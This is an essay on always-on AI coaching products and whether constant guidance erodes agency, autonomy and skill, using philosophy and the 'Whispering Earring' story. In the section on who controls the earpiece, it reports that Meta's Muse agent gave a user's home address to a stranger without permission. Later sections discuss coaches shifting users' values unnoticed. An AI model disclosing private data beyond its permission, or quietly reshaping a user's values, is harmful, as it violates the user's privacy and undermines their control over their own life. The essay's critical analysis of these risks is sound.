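# Continuous AI coaching of everyday behaviour and the erosion of human agency

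## What continuous AI coaching is and what it might erode

Continuous AI coaching is guidance from an AI system that observes a person throughout the day and offers prompts without waiting for a request each time, whereas a chatbot answers when its user types a question. The coaching system keeps a record of the user's habits, plans and past conversations, and often takes in sound or images from a phone, a watch or a pair of glasses. It gives a prompt when its software estimates that one would help, for example with a meal, a workout, an email or a family quarrel.

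Friends and parents have always given unasked advice, and fitness trackers have long told people to stand up. In 2025 and 2026, automated advice spread to more of daily life. The largest AI companies now sell proactive assistants, which start interactions themselves, and a single assistant can coach a person at work, at the gym and at dinner. Some critics think constant guidance weakens a person even when the advice is good. Defenders think a good coach helps people do what they already wanted to do but kept failing at. Others worry less about the amount of help than about manipulation and who controls the coach.

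### The products of late 2026

OpenAI released Pulse, a ChatGPT feature, on 25 September 2025, at first as a preview for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system goes through the user's saved memories, chat history and feedback each night, researches whatever looks relevant, and presents the results the next day as a short set of cards. A card might suggest a quick dinner or the next step in training for a triathlon. Users who connect their calendar may also get a reminder to buy a birthday present. The feed ends each day with a notice that there is no more to read, which OpenAI presents as a sign that it does not want to keep people scrolling.

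Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, explained the thinking behind Pulse in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, where she promised help "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, she compared this to the human assistants that wealthy people have always had. Pulse appears once a day, but OpenAI said at launch that it was exploring prompts "at the right moments throughout the day", such as a quick check before a meeting.

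On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that people message in its own app or on WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than the typical chatbot. It runs on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent remembers details mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. It can turn a recipe video into a grocery list, propose a dinner party menu while remembering what each guest cannot eat, and adjust a training plan when other parts of the user's life change. Most of this is free, and Meta says Muse is "coming soon to AI glasses".

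OpenAI's answer, Dots, followed on 29 September. Fried's *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026) reported that the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries, after which the dot works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents" and as an extension of the user. The Japanese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns the user's preferences and ways of thinking over time, and that it shows its worth when it delivers finished work before the user has thought to ask for it. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In the domestic examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill or spots a clash in the volunteer schedule for an event the user is organising.

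Most of the items on that list are errands rather than coaching. A dot that pursues a refund does the job itself, while a coach prompts the user to do it. Muse's training plan and Pulse's dinner ideas count as coaching. But the same software does both, and both rely on its ability to notice something about a person's life and raise it unasked.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives the fullest description of coaching proper in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he posted on 10 August 2026, a month before Muse appeared. He describes an agent that works around the clock on a person's relationships, health, career, finances and home. His own agent monitors his sleep, then watches him train and gives feedback. For his daughter, who loves to bake, it plans recipes for the two of them to make each weekend, orders the ingredients and "offers suggestions as we're baking". He expects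 people to use such agents through glasses, among other devices, so they can stay present with the people they care about, and he promises "an abundance of personal agency". Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, called the picture dystopian when she spoke to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*.

The hardware for this partly exists. At its 2025 Connect event, Meta said the AI in its glasses would go from needing a wake word to being an "always-available assistant", but acknowledged that running it all day was still a technical challenge. Meta's *Charting the Next Frontier With AI* describes glasses as a second pair of eyes and ears that will eventually become "a fully proactive helper". MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report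 of a prototype that collects audio continuously and takes a photo every few seconds so that the wearer can later ask an AI about their day.

In-ear devices are less far along. Google sells earbuds that give wearers access to its Gemini assistant. The University of Michigan's *Kickstarter for Buddie* describes open-source earbuds that engineers built to listen constantly, so that a language model has the context of the wearer's life when it answers a question aloud. A team at the University of Washington (2025) made prototype headphones that use the way speakers take turns to work out who is in the wearer's conversation, and play back only those voices. Eleven testers rated the filtered sound more than twice as favourably as the unfiltered sound. Start-ups are also working on in-ear devices, according to *From music to mind reading*, an AFP report from the CES electronics show in January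 2026, published by Prothom Alo. These devices listen, clean up sound and answer questions. An earpiece that gives unrequested advice on what to say during a conversation would combine abilities that already exist separately.

### The coaching loop

A woman might wear such an earpiece during a hard conversation with her sister. Their mother has died, the sister wants to sell the house quickly, and the last time they discussed it one of them hung up. The earpiece listens to both of them and occasionally whispers a line to the woman.

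The assistant first uses a microphone to pick up both voices, including their volume, speed, interruptions and silences. A watch may add heart rate, and the assistant's memory supplies what the woman has told it about the earlier quarrel. From these signals, the software infers that the woman is probably angry and that her sister has probably just accused her of something. This inference can be badly wrong, since people may also raise their voices because the kitchen is noisy.

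The software then has to decide whether to speak at all. A prompt takes the woman's attention when she has least to spare, and poor prompts make her less patient with later ones. Andy Matuschak, a designer of tools for thinking, wrote in his notes on one proactive assistant that after a handful of weak suggestions he would probably start ignoring its messages. If the expected benefit is large enough, the earpiece delivers a short line during a pause: "Ask what she's afraid will happen if you wait." Finally, the software records whether the woman used the line and how her sister responded, and adjusts what it does next time.

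Health researchers worked out this structure well before Muse or Dots and called it the just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani et al., 2018) describes its parts. The aim is to give a person the right type and amount of support at the right time, as their state and surroundings change, for instance through a phone app for people who are trying to drink less. Decision points are the times when the program must choose whether to act, which may come at fixed hours, every few minutes, or whenever the user reports a craving. Tailoring variables are the facts about the person used to make that choice, such as location, mood or time since the last drink. Decision rules specify which form of support the program offers for which values of those variables. The program can also offer nothing, which is often the best option because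 people tire of interruptions and are not always able to use help.

A decision rule is a function d such that A_t = d(S_t), where S_t is the set of tailoring variables at decision point t and A_t is the option the program picks. A crude rule for the earpiece might check every ten seconds whether the sister has interrupted twice in the past minute and the woman has asked no questions. If both are true, the earpiece whispers a question for the woman to ask. Otherwise, it stays silent.

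The health researchers' design also requires builders to write down a distal outcome, which is the long-term goal, and proximal outcomes, the short-term changes that should lead to it. For the earpiece, a sensible proximal outcome is that the sister keeps talking without raising her voice. The distal outcome is harder to pick. It could be that the two are still on speaking terms in a year, or that the woman learns to have such conversations by herself. The coach would behave differently depending on which goal it was built for.

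Consumer assistants run a looser version of the loop. A language model replaces the written rule, so nobody can read d line by line and predict what the assistant will say. Much of the learning signal comes from user reactions, such as the thumbs up or thumbs down that Pulse users give cards. These ratings indicate fairly well whether a card seemed useful that morning, but they are very weak evidence of whether the person is getting better at anything.

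Speed also matters. Pulse has in effect one decision point a night, and someone who reads a card over breakfast has hours to think it over or forget it. Suggestions during baking arrive within minutes or seconds of what they concern. The earpiece gives the woman only about the length of a pause in conversation to compare a prompt with her own judgement before she has to speak.

### Two senses of "invisible"

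People call this kind of guidance invisible, and they can mean either of two quite different things.

The coaching may be invisible to the other people present. The sister does not know about the earpiece and thinks the woman is speaking unassisted. Designers pursue this invisibility deliberately, for reasons of politeness. Google Research's *Sensible Agent* notes that speaking commands aloud to a pair of glasses is awkward in company, and proposes a framework for interacting unobtrusively with a proactive agent. Meta's prototype glasses raise the same issue more sharply because they record continuously. Meta's current glasses light a small LED when the wearer takes photos or films, but MacRumors reports that the company's executives would rather leave it off during continuous recording.

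Users may also fail to notice guidance. The woman hears every whisper from the earpiece, but after six months she may no longer register the prompts as coming from outside, much as a driver stops hearing the satnav as a voice. Other influences are hidden from her from the start. She cannot tell which prompts the software withheld, or why it raised the subject of the house today. Similarly, a Pulse user sees only the cards the system chose to show that morning. OpenAI says it hopes ChatGPT will become something that "quietly accelerates" its user's work and ideas, and it is easy to stop noticing quiet help.

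One kind of invisibility can occur without the other. The whole family can see a smart speaker on the kitchen counter, but the order in which it reads out recipes may still shape what they eat for years without anyone noticing. On its first day, the whispering earpiece is hidden from the sister but obvious to the woman. Hiding it from the sister is mostly a matter of honesty and privacy between the two of them, while any influence the woman herself fails to notice bears on whether she is still running her own life.

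### Agency, autonomy and skill

"Running her own life" covers several different abilities, and arguments about AI coaching often slide from one to another.

Agency is the fairly modest capacity to form intentions and act on them. If a woman decides to ring her sister and then does, she has exercised agency, wherever the idea came from.

Autonomy requires more, namely that a person govern her life by values and reasons that are her own. Philosophers usually divide it into two conditions. The competence condition requires that she can understand her situation, reason about it, and control herself well enough to act on her conclusions. The authenticity condition requires that the values she reasons from are really hers. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value hers. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, started from the fact that people have desires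 about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving, so when he takes it he acts against a will that he identifies with. A willing addict takes the same drug and does not object to his craving. Gerald Dworkin (1988), in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, built on this idea by defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

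One objection is that someone else may have planted the higher-order preferences too. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, responded by considering how a desire came about. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process, provided that nothing was disabling her ability to reflect and she was not deceiving herself. This account is especially useful for thinking about a coach that stays for years, because by then the coach may have helped to form the values by which the woman judges its advice. Asking whether she endorses the advice today will not reveal this influence. One has to ask whether she would still accept those values if she saw how she had come by them.

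Skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task well. Its natural measure is unaided performance, meaning how well the person does with the assistant switched off. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill through reliance on help. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because help was there from the start. A forty-year-old woman who has got through many family arguments but now falters without her AI coach's earpiece has been deskilled. A fifteen-year-old who has had a coach in her ear since her first serious falling-out with a friend risks never-skilling. Researchers can test for deskilling with a withdrawal test, which compares the woman's unaided performance before and after the period of assistance. The teenager has no "before" to measure, so the only useful comparison is with people who learned without a coach.

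People usually have agency, autonomy and skill together, but they can lose one and keep the others. Suppose the woman has become hopeless at these conversations without the earpiece. She still wants to repair things with her sister, for reasons she has thought about and stands by, and she acts on that wish every Sunday. She has lost a skill but kept her agency and autonomy, just as someone who can no longer do long division may still run their life well with a calculator.

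Now suppose the coach has taught her well enough that she could manage the whole conversation unaided, but over many months its prompts have made her care less about staying close to her sister and more about winning. She still forms intentions and carries them out skilfully, so her agency and skill are intact. But if she would be appalled to learn how the change came about, she fails Christman's test for autonomy.

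The most awkward case is the one in which only agency fails. The woman might decide on Saturday, after careful thought, to repeat whatever she hears through the earpiece on Sunday. She could handle the conversation herself, and her decision to hand it over reflects her own values. But during the conversation she forms no intentions about what to say. Her agency lapses for an hour under an arrangement she chose autonomously. Her autonomy survives only because the lapse is brief. Someone who never formed intentions could hardly govern her life by her own values, so a long enough loss of agency becomes a loss of autonomy.

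Losing a skill can also reduce autonomy, depending on the skill. Someone who can no longer read a map still more or less meets the competence condition, but someone who can no longer notice that they are angry, or work out what they want from a sister, has lost part of what people use to reflect on their values. A coach for conversations and family life bears much more directly on these abilities than a satnav does.

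### Changing the earpiece

The example does not yet specify who controls the coach, whether it gives reasons, or whether its help fades. How we judge the woman's case may depend on all three.

She might control it herself, having told it what she wants from the conversation and what it must never suggest. Or a company might set its aims, or an estate agent who earns a commission if the house sells. Meta and OpenAI both stress that the user is in charge, and they do describe real controls. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, keeps a log of everything it does, forgets specific things on request and, Meta says, does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that the research Dots carry out unasked uses read-only tools, so it cannot send messages or alter anything in a connected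 app. Such checks address a real problem. TechSpot also reports that Muse once gave a user's home address, without permission, to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. But the checks mostly govern what an agent sees and what it does to the outside world. They would not stop a whispered suggestion, which sends no email and spends no money. Pulse comes closer to giving users control over the advice itself, since they can tell it which topics to cover, but choosing a topic does not determine what the coach tries to achieve when that topic comes up.

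The coach might also give reasons. Instead of just telling the woman "Ask about the roof", it could say "Ask about the roof, because she's brought it up twice and you haven't answered." The woman can then check the reason against her memory of the last ten minutes, and reject the advice if she thinks her sister was joking. Reasons take time to say and hear, which is a serious drawback in the middle of an argument, so a coach might hold them back until afterwards.

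The help might also fade over time. An earpiece could prompt its user often in the first month, rarely by the sixth and then not at all, or it could prompt them as often in the third year as in the first week. Zuckerberg's essay promises everyone a tutor and coach of unlimited patience for learning anything they like. But when Meta and OpenAI announced Muse and Pulse, they described improvement in the assistant, which gets sharper or more personal the longer someone uses it. Neither announcement mentions prompting users less as they improve.

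These settings vary independently. The woman could choose her own coach, get a reason for every line it suggests, and still need it at every family gathering for the rest of her life. The estate agent's coach could fade on schedule and leave her able, on her own, to talk her sister into a price she would once have refused to consider.

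## The view that constant guidance weakens the person even when the advice is good

On this view, a person who hears the right answer all day stops working it out. The woman would therefore lose something even if she controlled the earpiece herself, it never lied to her, and its advice was usually better than anything she would have thought of. The easier objection, that the coach works for the estate agent, would not apply in that case.

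### "The Whispering Earring"

The best-known version of this worry is "The Whispering Earring", a short story that the blogger Scott Alexander posted in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). When someone first puts the earring on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion, and from then on it advises on the wearer's decisions. Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have decided alone. The earring has no goals of its own. It tells wearers what will make them happiest, which on some days means doing a poor job at work and going back to bed.

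The earring first advises its wearer on major life decisions, then, as it gets to know them, on bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it speaks in hisses and clicks that each correspond to a muscle movement, and wearers respond by reflex. Most end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. Then a visitor named Kadmi Rachumion looks into the earring's history and confirms that its first suggestion to every wearer was to remove it. He questions the priests who prepare the dead for burial, and they admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and language, had wasted away, while the regions that handle reflexes had swollen. Kadmi puts the earring on, talks with it for two hours, takes it off and has it locked in the deepest vault.

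The story's chronicle of 274 wearers records nobody who regretted following the earring's advice and nobody who disobeyed it without regret. But everyone who kept the earring on had disobeyed its first piece of advice, which was to take it off. Read strictly, the chronicle implies that they all regretted wearing it, however well the rest of their lives went. Keeping the earring on can be a mistake even if all its later advice is right for someone who is going to keep it on.

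Alexander later said he had meant to warn against becoming too powerful oneself, but many readers have taken the story as a warning about handing over one's decisions. One early reader complained in the comments that the wasted brains made the choice too easy, since nobody would knowingly wear such a thing. The reader proposed "Consequence Glasses" of adjustable strength, which make good choices look and taste better and bad ones less appealing. Salad becomes delicious, and people pitching bad career moves sound annoying. The wearer never obeys anyone, so it is much harder to say what the wearer has lost. A daily feed like Pulse, which shows some cards and leaves out others, is in this respect closer to the glasses than to the earring.

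### The argument from deference

Without the magic, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agency consists partly in exercising judgement, which means weighing up a situation and deciding what to do about it.
2. Exercising judgement also keeps it in working order.
3. When an adviser judges better than a person does, the person has good reason to defer to it.
4. A constant coach judges better on most of the day's decisions, so the person has good reason to defer on most of them.
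5. Someone who defers on most decisions exercises little judgement.

Therefore a person can act sensibly at every step and still end up with less agency and less of the ability she would need to get it back.

The argument contains two claims about harm, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that judging for oneself is part of agency, so the woman loses something on the first afternoon she repeats lines from the earpiece, even if her own ability never fades. The second is that judgement is maintained by practice, so she loses more of it as the years pass and notices when the earpiece stops working.

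The incentive to defer to the coach is stronger than it may look. Suppose the woman repeatedly has to choose between two things to say, and the coach picks the better one 19 times out of 20. When a prompt feels wrong to her, overruling it will improve her results only if more than half of the prompts that feel wrong are in fact bad. Because good prompts outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to doubt a bad prompt as a good one. If the coach were right only four times out of five, she would have to be more than four times as likely. So as the coach improves, she must be better at spotting its mistakes before she gains by overruling it, yet she gets less and less practice at using her own judgement.

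*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives a reason to expect that her doubts will be far too unreliable to catch the coach's mistakes. People can use most tools skilfully because they can tell when the tools are failing. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient has stopped holding their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan. AI systems mostly lack such signs, so users struggle to tell when to rely on the output and when to check it. Bad advice from the earpiece sounds as fluent as good advice. The earring never needed such signs because it was never wrong. With a coach that is only usually right, always deferring may give the woman the best average result, but she will also act on all its mistakes.

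### Whether choosing matters apart from the result

The classic defence of judging for oneself is in chapter 3 of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, whereas choosing it himself requires him to observe, reason about what will happen, gather material for the decision, make it, and have the self-control to stick to it. He accepted that a person might be guided along a good path without doing any of this, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the imperfect people of his day with automatons that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers.

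Mill treated custom as evidence of what other people had learned from experience, and thought it deserved some deference. But their experience might be too narrow, or they might have misread it. The lessons they drew might also be sound and still not suit a particular person. Even when a custom is good and suitable, someone who follows it merely because it is the custom gets no practice in "discerning or in desiring what is best".

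Much of this objection does not apply to a personal coach, which can draw on far more experience than any village had and knows the woman's circumstances. Only the complaint about practice still fully applies, and Mill aimed it at blind conformity. He had a higher opinion of following custom intelligently. If the woman hears through the earpiece that her sister has mentioned the roof twice, and sees why that matters, she has used her judgement in taking the advice. Mill's case is therefore strongest against instructions that come without reasons and too fast to think about.

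Turkle's objection to Zuckerberg's agent concerns a different loss, that of enjoyment. She told Osmonbekov that his vision would "delegate things that other people savor", and asked what the AI was doing that a loving father could not or would not want to do. Zuckerberg may never lose the ability to pick a recipe with his daughter, but choosing it together is part of what makes the afternoon worth having. One of the first readers of Alexander's story made a similar point about chess, that a computer could supply better moves but playing them would be boring.

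This objection applies more to some people and activities than to others. Few people enjoy comparing flour prices, and some parents find meal planning a chore that takes time they would rather spend with their children. Turkle herself said that people will have to work out what they find burdensome enough to delegate. The objection gives people a good reason to keep certain activities for themselves, but it is a weak argument against coaching in general. A loyal coach that understood what the two of them enjoyed would keep quiet while they chose the recipe.

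The 2026 essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* tests the idea that agency requires judgement further. It points out that people already delegate constantly, since nobody consciously works out the muscle contractions needed to pronounce a word. Whether it matters that a device takes over more of the work may depend on which part it takes over. An ordinary speaker leaves the muscles to her nervous system, but they carry out something she meant to say. A wearer whom the earring tells to become a soldier still has to decide to do it and work out how. Once the earring dictates muscle movements, the wearer has no intentions left to carry out. An earpiece that supplies whole sentences falls between these cases, since it already does part of what the woman would count as her side of the conversation.

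### Whether practice keeps judgement alive

Researchers can measure how quickly drivers, pilots and doctors lose particular skills. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has made the most developed case that people could lose moral skills in the same way. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. An honest person not only wants to tell the truth but has learned, by doing it many times, whom to tell, when, in what way and how much. People can have this skill without being virtuous, because they may fail to use it or use it for bad reasons, but they cannot become virtuous without it. Vallor feared that automated weapons would cause what she called moral deskilling by depriving soldiers of the practice through which they learn to use force ethically, even if a human still supervised the machines.

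Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended the idea to new media and social robots. It applies readily to the earpiece. Knowing how much of the truth her sister can take in this afternoon is the kind of skill Vallor describes, and the woman loses practice at it when a coach picks her moments for her.

Vallor did not think the loss was inevitable. She treated deskilling as an empirical question that depends on how people use a technology, and noted that similar fears about the telephone in the 1920s had looked like moral panic. She also thought technology could improve people's moral skills, although market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way. In her account of honesty, learners begin with guidance from someone who is already honest. A commenter on Alexander's story asked whether the earring helped its wearers grow or held them back, which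 seems the right question to ask about any real coach. Vallor held that practice maintains judgement, but some guidance is a form of practice. Her premise therefore counts much more against a coach that makes the woman's choices for her than against one that helps her learn to make them.

Judgement may also not be a single ability. Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, argues that humans have no global moral skill, meaning a capacity to act excellently across the whole of life. At best they have more local skills, and even those fail easily. If he is right, Mill's comparison of the mind to a muscle is misleading. Letting a coach plan her meals would not make the woman worse at talking to her sister, though making hard decisions at work would not keep her good at those conversations either. The damage would then depend on how many parts of life the coach covers, and the companies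 described earlier want it to cover nearly all of them.

Someone who grew up with such a coach might not notice that anything was missing. The philosopher Charles Ess describes an extreme in which people no longer suffer from being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what pursuing autonomy was about. That is never-skilling applied to autonomy, and it would make users' satisfaction poor evidence that the coaching was harmless.

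### Whether an adviser can know better what to value

A coach can know better than its user how to reach a goal, but it is less clear that it can know better which goals the user should have. Alexander settles this in his story by defining better advice as advice that makes the wearer happier. But the woman might prefer an honest quarrel to a contented silence, and a coach that steered her towards contentment would be making a choice that was hers to make.

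The coach might still know some things about her values that she does not. Its records could show that she is miserable for days after every argument she wins, and she would be foolish to ignore that evidence. But how much she should forgive her sister may have no answer until she makes up her mind, in which case the coach cannot know it in advance. On such matters, the premise that she has reason to defer to a better judge fails, though she may well want something to think aloud with.

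Even a very ambitious plan for personal AI leaves the user to decide what is worth doing. Gwern (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes a "digital twin", a language model trained to emulate one person's values and preferences, and has founded a start-up to pursue the idea. The twin works out how to carry out the person's decisions and asks when it is unsure. Gwern does not expect to prevent the twin's values from drifting, and thinks it enough to keep the drift too slow and subtle to matter much within one human lifetime. The main protection is that the person keeps correcting the twin, which works only if the person's own values have not drifted along with the twin's.

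Buijsman and colleagues explain how that could happen. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, which applies the competence and authenticity conditions to a single area of skill, so a person can lose autonomy in one area and keep it in others. Like Christman, they look at how a person came by her values, and they propose as a basic condition that she be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the change fits who she is. They argue that repeated use of an AI system can change people's values without their noticing, and cite an experiment in which most people who wrote with a slanted assistant did not detect the slant.

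On this view, having one's values changed is worse than losing competence. People can sometimes recover a skill by doing without the AI coach, but a person whose values have changed may not know which were originally hers, and may not want the old ones back.

Such a shift can happen without anyone intending it. If the earpiece learns from what calms the sister down, it will suggest soothing lines more and more often. After a few years the woman may care more about calm than about candour, even if every prompt was honest and good advice at the time.

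### Where the saved effort goes

Even if the woman defers on most decisions, she may not use her judgment any less, because when she doesn't have to think about dinner, she can think about her sister. Buijsman and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They think a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if they now produce better code with an AI system. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious.

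Some history also supports the optimists. Vallor noted in 2013 that computers had relieved many workers of filing and copying and moved them to more demanding work. But in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* she doubts that the pattern will continue, because machine expertise, "or the semblance of it", will increasingly look like an attractive substitute for human expertise in many kinds of work. All-day coaching raises the same problem at home. A satnav frees a driver to talk to her passenger, but an AI coach in her earpiece can offer to guide that conversation too, along with anything else she turns her effort to.

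People can refuse guidance. One of Alexander's readers said they would wear the earring for a day or two each week, and would take it off for a month if it ever recommended something they could see no plausible reason for. This sensible policy shows a weakness in the argument from deference, which depends on people deciding about each prompt separately. Someone who sets a rule in advance does not have to find a reason to overrule the coach each time it is right.

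Whether such a policy is worthwhile depends on what the person cares about. Suppose that following one prompt improves today's result by one unit, but weakens the woman's judgement enough to reduce the result of each later decision she makes alone by a thousandth of a unit. If she has 2,000 such decisions ahead of her, she gains one unit and loses two, so deferring is not sensible. If the coach will always be with her, she will make no decisions alone and the loss never occurs. Someone who cares only about results, and who is right about how long the coach will be around, therefore never has reason to regret a sensible decision to defer. The argument works against a permanent and reliable coach only if judging is worth something apart from its results, as Mill and Vallor believe.

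### Whether the wearer is still there

Not everyone agrees. One of the first commenters on Scott Alexander's story asked why it matters who lives such a successful life, as long as someone does. Alexander asked in reply whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals, and lived about the same life, only better.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* suggests that the earring might not harm its wearers. It argues that because they go on leading coherent lives with almost no neocortex, the earring must now hold whatever used to guide them. If it preserves their memories, loves and goals, they have moved to better hardware and lost little. The essay compares the earring to the jewels in Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", which learn to mirror a person's brain and then replace it. It also appeals to the philosopher Derek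 Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. The essay's author takes stimulants for ADHD and sees them as a way to carry out existing wishes. On this view, people who object to the earring value effort for its own sake, when it was only a way of coping without perfect advice. The essay treats the earring's opening warning as a way of seeking consent from people who might regard the process as death.

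But the earring is a poor match for Egan's jewel. The jewel is supposed to do what the brain would have done, mistakes included, while the earring always recommends something better than the wearer would have chosen. A faithful copy of the woman would lose her temper with her sister whenever she would have, but the earring would not let her. The two would reach decisions differently even if the earring were made of living brain cells. The essay itself mentions a LessWrong commenter, uugr, who objected that the earring might know exactly what would make a person happy and still not *be* that person. The comparison with stimulants has a similar weakness, because someone who takes them still decides which tasks to start.

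One commenter on the essay argued that everyone changes over twenty years and hardly anyone minds, so a modest difference between a person and their copy should not matter either. Another replied that ordinary change is continuous while copying is a jump. That may be a problem for uploading a mind, but the earring takes over gradually. The cause of the change seems more important. Over twenty years, the woman might grow more patient by living through quarrels and reflecting on them. With the earring, she would act patiently because it had worked out that patience would benefit her. A person who fully understood this and welcomed it, as the essay's author says they might, could perhaps pass Christman's test. The wearers in the chronicle are less convincing examples of consent, if they did all regret ignoring the first warning.

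The essay does not extend its defence to present-day assistants, which it says are not known to preserve a user's values when the user delegates deeply. The idea that the wearer lives on in the device also requires the device to contain the wearer, and Gwern complains that the memory features of current chatbots typically store simple facts, such as that the user lives in San Francisco. If the woman's feel for her sister fades, the earpiece has no copy of it, only general conversational ability and some notes about her family.

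## The view that a good coach extends a person's agency

Defenders of coaching point out that people often fail to do what they intend. They forget appointments, put off seeing the doctor, and say things they later regret. Defenders think a coach that helps people carry out more of their own intentions gives them more agency. There are four main arguments for this view, and they require quite different things of the coach.

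### The coach as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the skull, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. One of their examples was the video game Tetris, in which players must work out whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. This argument challenges critics of the earpiece, who tend to assume that whatever it does, the woman has stopped doing.

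Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory. If they are right, interfering with someone's notebook may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

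They listed four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, automatically endorses what he reads there, and consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They thought the past endorsement requirement was debatable. In the comments on the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, someone signing as "djc" and writing as one of the paper's authors said that they had not offered the four as necessary and sufficient conditions.

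An all-day coach could come close to meeting the conditions for being part of its user's mind. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I." *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that an AI system running in the background could become part of its user's cognition if the system and user adapt to each other and are causally coupled, and the system performs the same function as the mental process it replaces.

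But a phobia is also part of a person's mind, and most people with one would like to lose it. Alexander's earring would probably meet those three criteria within a few years. The extended mind thesis does show that outside help need not reduce the person's own thinking, which is a real problem for the critics. To show that the help increases her agency, its defenders must also show that the new part of her mind serves her own purposes.

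### Accepting a prompt without checking it

Critics of coaching fear automatic endorsement. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, and a woman who accepted every whisper without checking it would have stopped judging for herself. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that language models are often confident when they are wrong, so people should not endorse their output automatically. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Clark admits to a dilemma in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*: the better a device works as part of someone's mind, the less room she has to use any skill in deciding whether to believe it.

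One reply is that people also accept most of what they remember and doubt it only with effort, and few would say this makes them less autonomous. But a company can change how an AI coach works overnight with a software update, which it can't do to a person's memory.

Clark replies that much of the checking happens below conscious thought. The brain constantly predicts what will come next, and a suggestion that fits badly may feel wrong before the user can say why. A review of *Extended Epistemology* quotes his 2008 version of the condition, which required only that people endorse the information "more-or-less automatically". His 2025 article on generative AI adds some conscious discipline. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that ensure delegated thinking improves rather than degrades a person's own. This helps when bad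 advice feels odd, but much less with the fluent mistakes that Buijsman and colleagues expect from AI systems.

The best reply relies on past endorsement, the feature that Clark and Chalmers were least sure about. Otto doesn't need to check an entry because he already checked it when he wrote it down. Suppose the woman decides on Saturday to ask her sister about the roof. If the earpiece whispers "the roof" on Sunday, she can follow the prompt without thinking and still be acting on her own judgement. But if it whispers "Ask what she's afraid will happen if you wait", a language model has only just composed the prompt and she has never considered it. She has to judge it on the spot, as she would advice from anyone else.

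Some later defenders of the extended mind would count the new line as well. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who hold that a tool can extend thinking by complementing the brain, even if it doesn't do the same job as any part of it. On this view, an unfamiliar suggestion could become part of the woman's thinking if she thought it over and developed it. She might well do that with a card she reads at breakfast, but she would hardly have time during a pause in a quarrel.

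A proactive coach also differs from Otto's notebook because it starts the conversation, whereas Otto opens the notebook when he wants something. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) encountered this problem in *ChatGPT, extended* after building a chatbot that answers questions in Clark's manner. A separate app searches 58 of his publications and passes the relevant passages to the language model. They doubt that the model has an extended mind, because it does not initiate the search. Since the app begins and ends every exchange, the model seems more like part of the app's system than the app seems like part of the model's. They also imagine a helper called George, who looks things up for Otto. George might still belong to Otto's extended mind, whether he responds to Otto's requests or watches him and anticipates what he will need.

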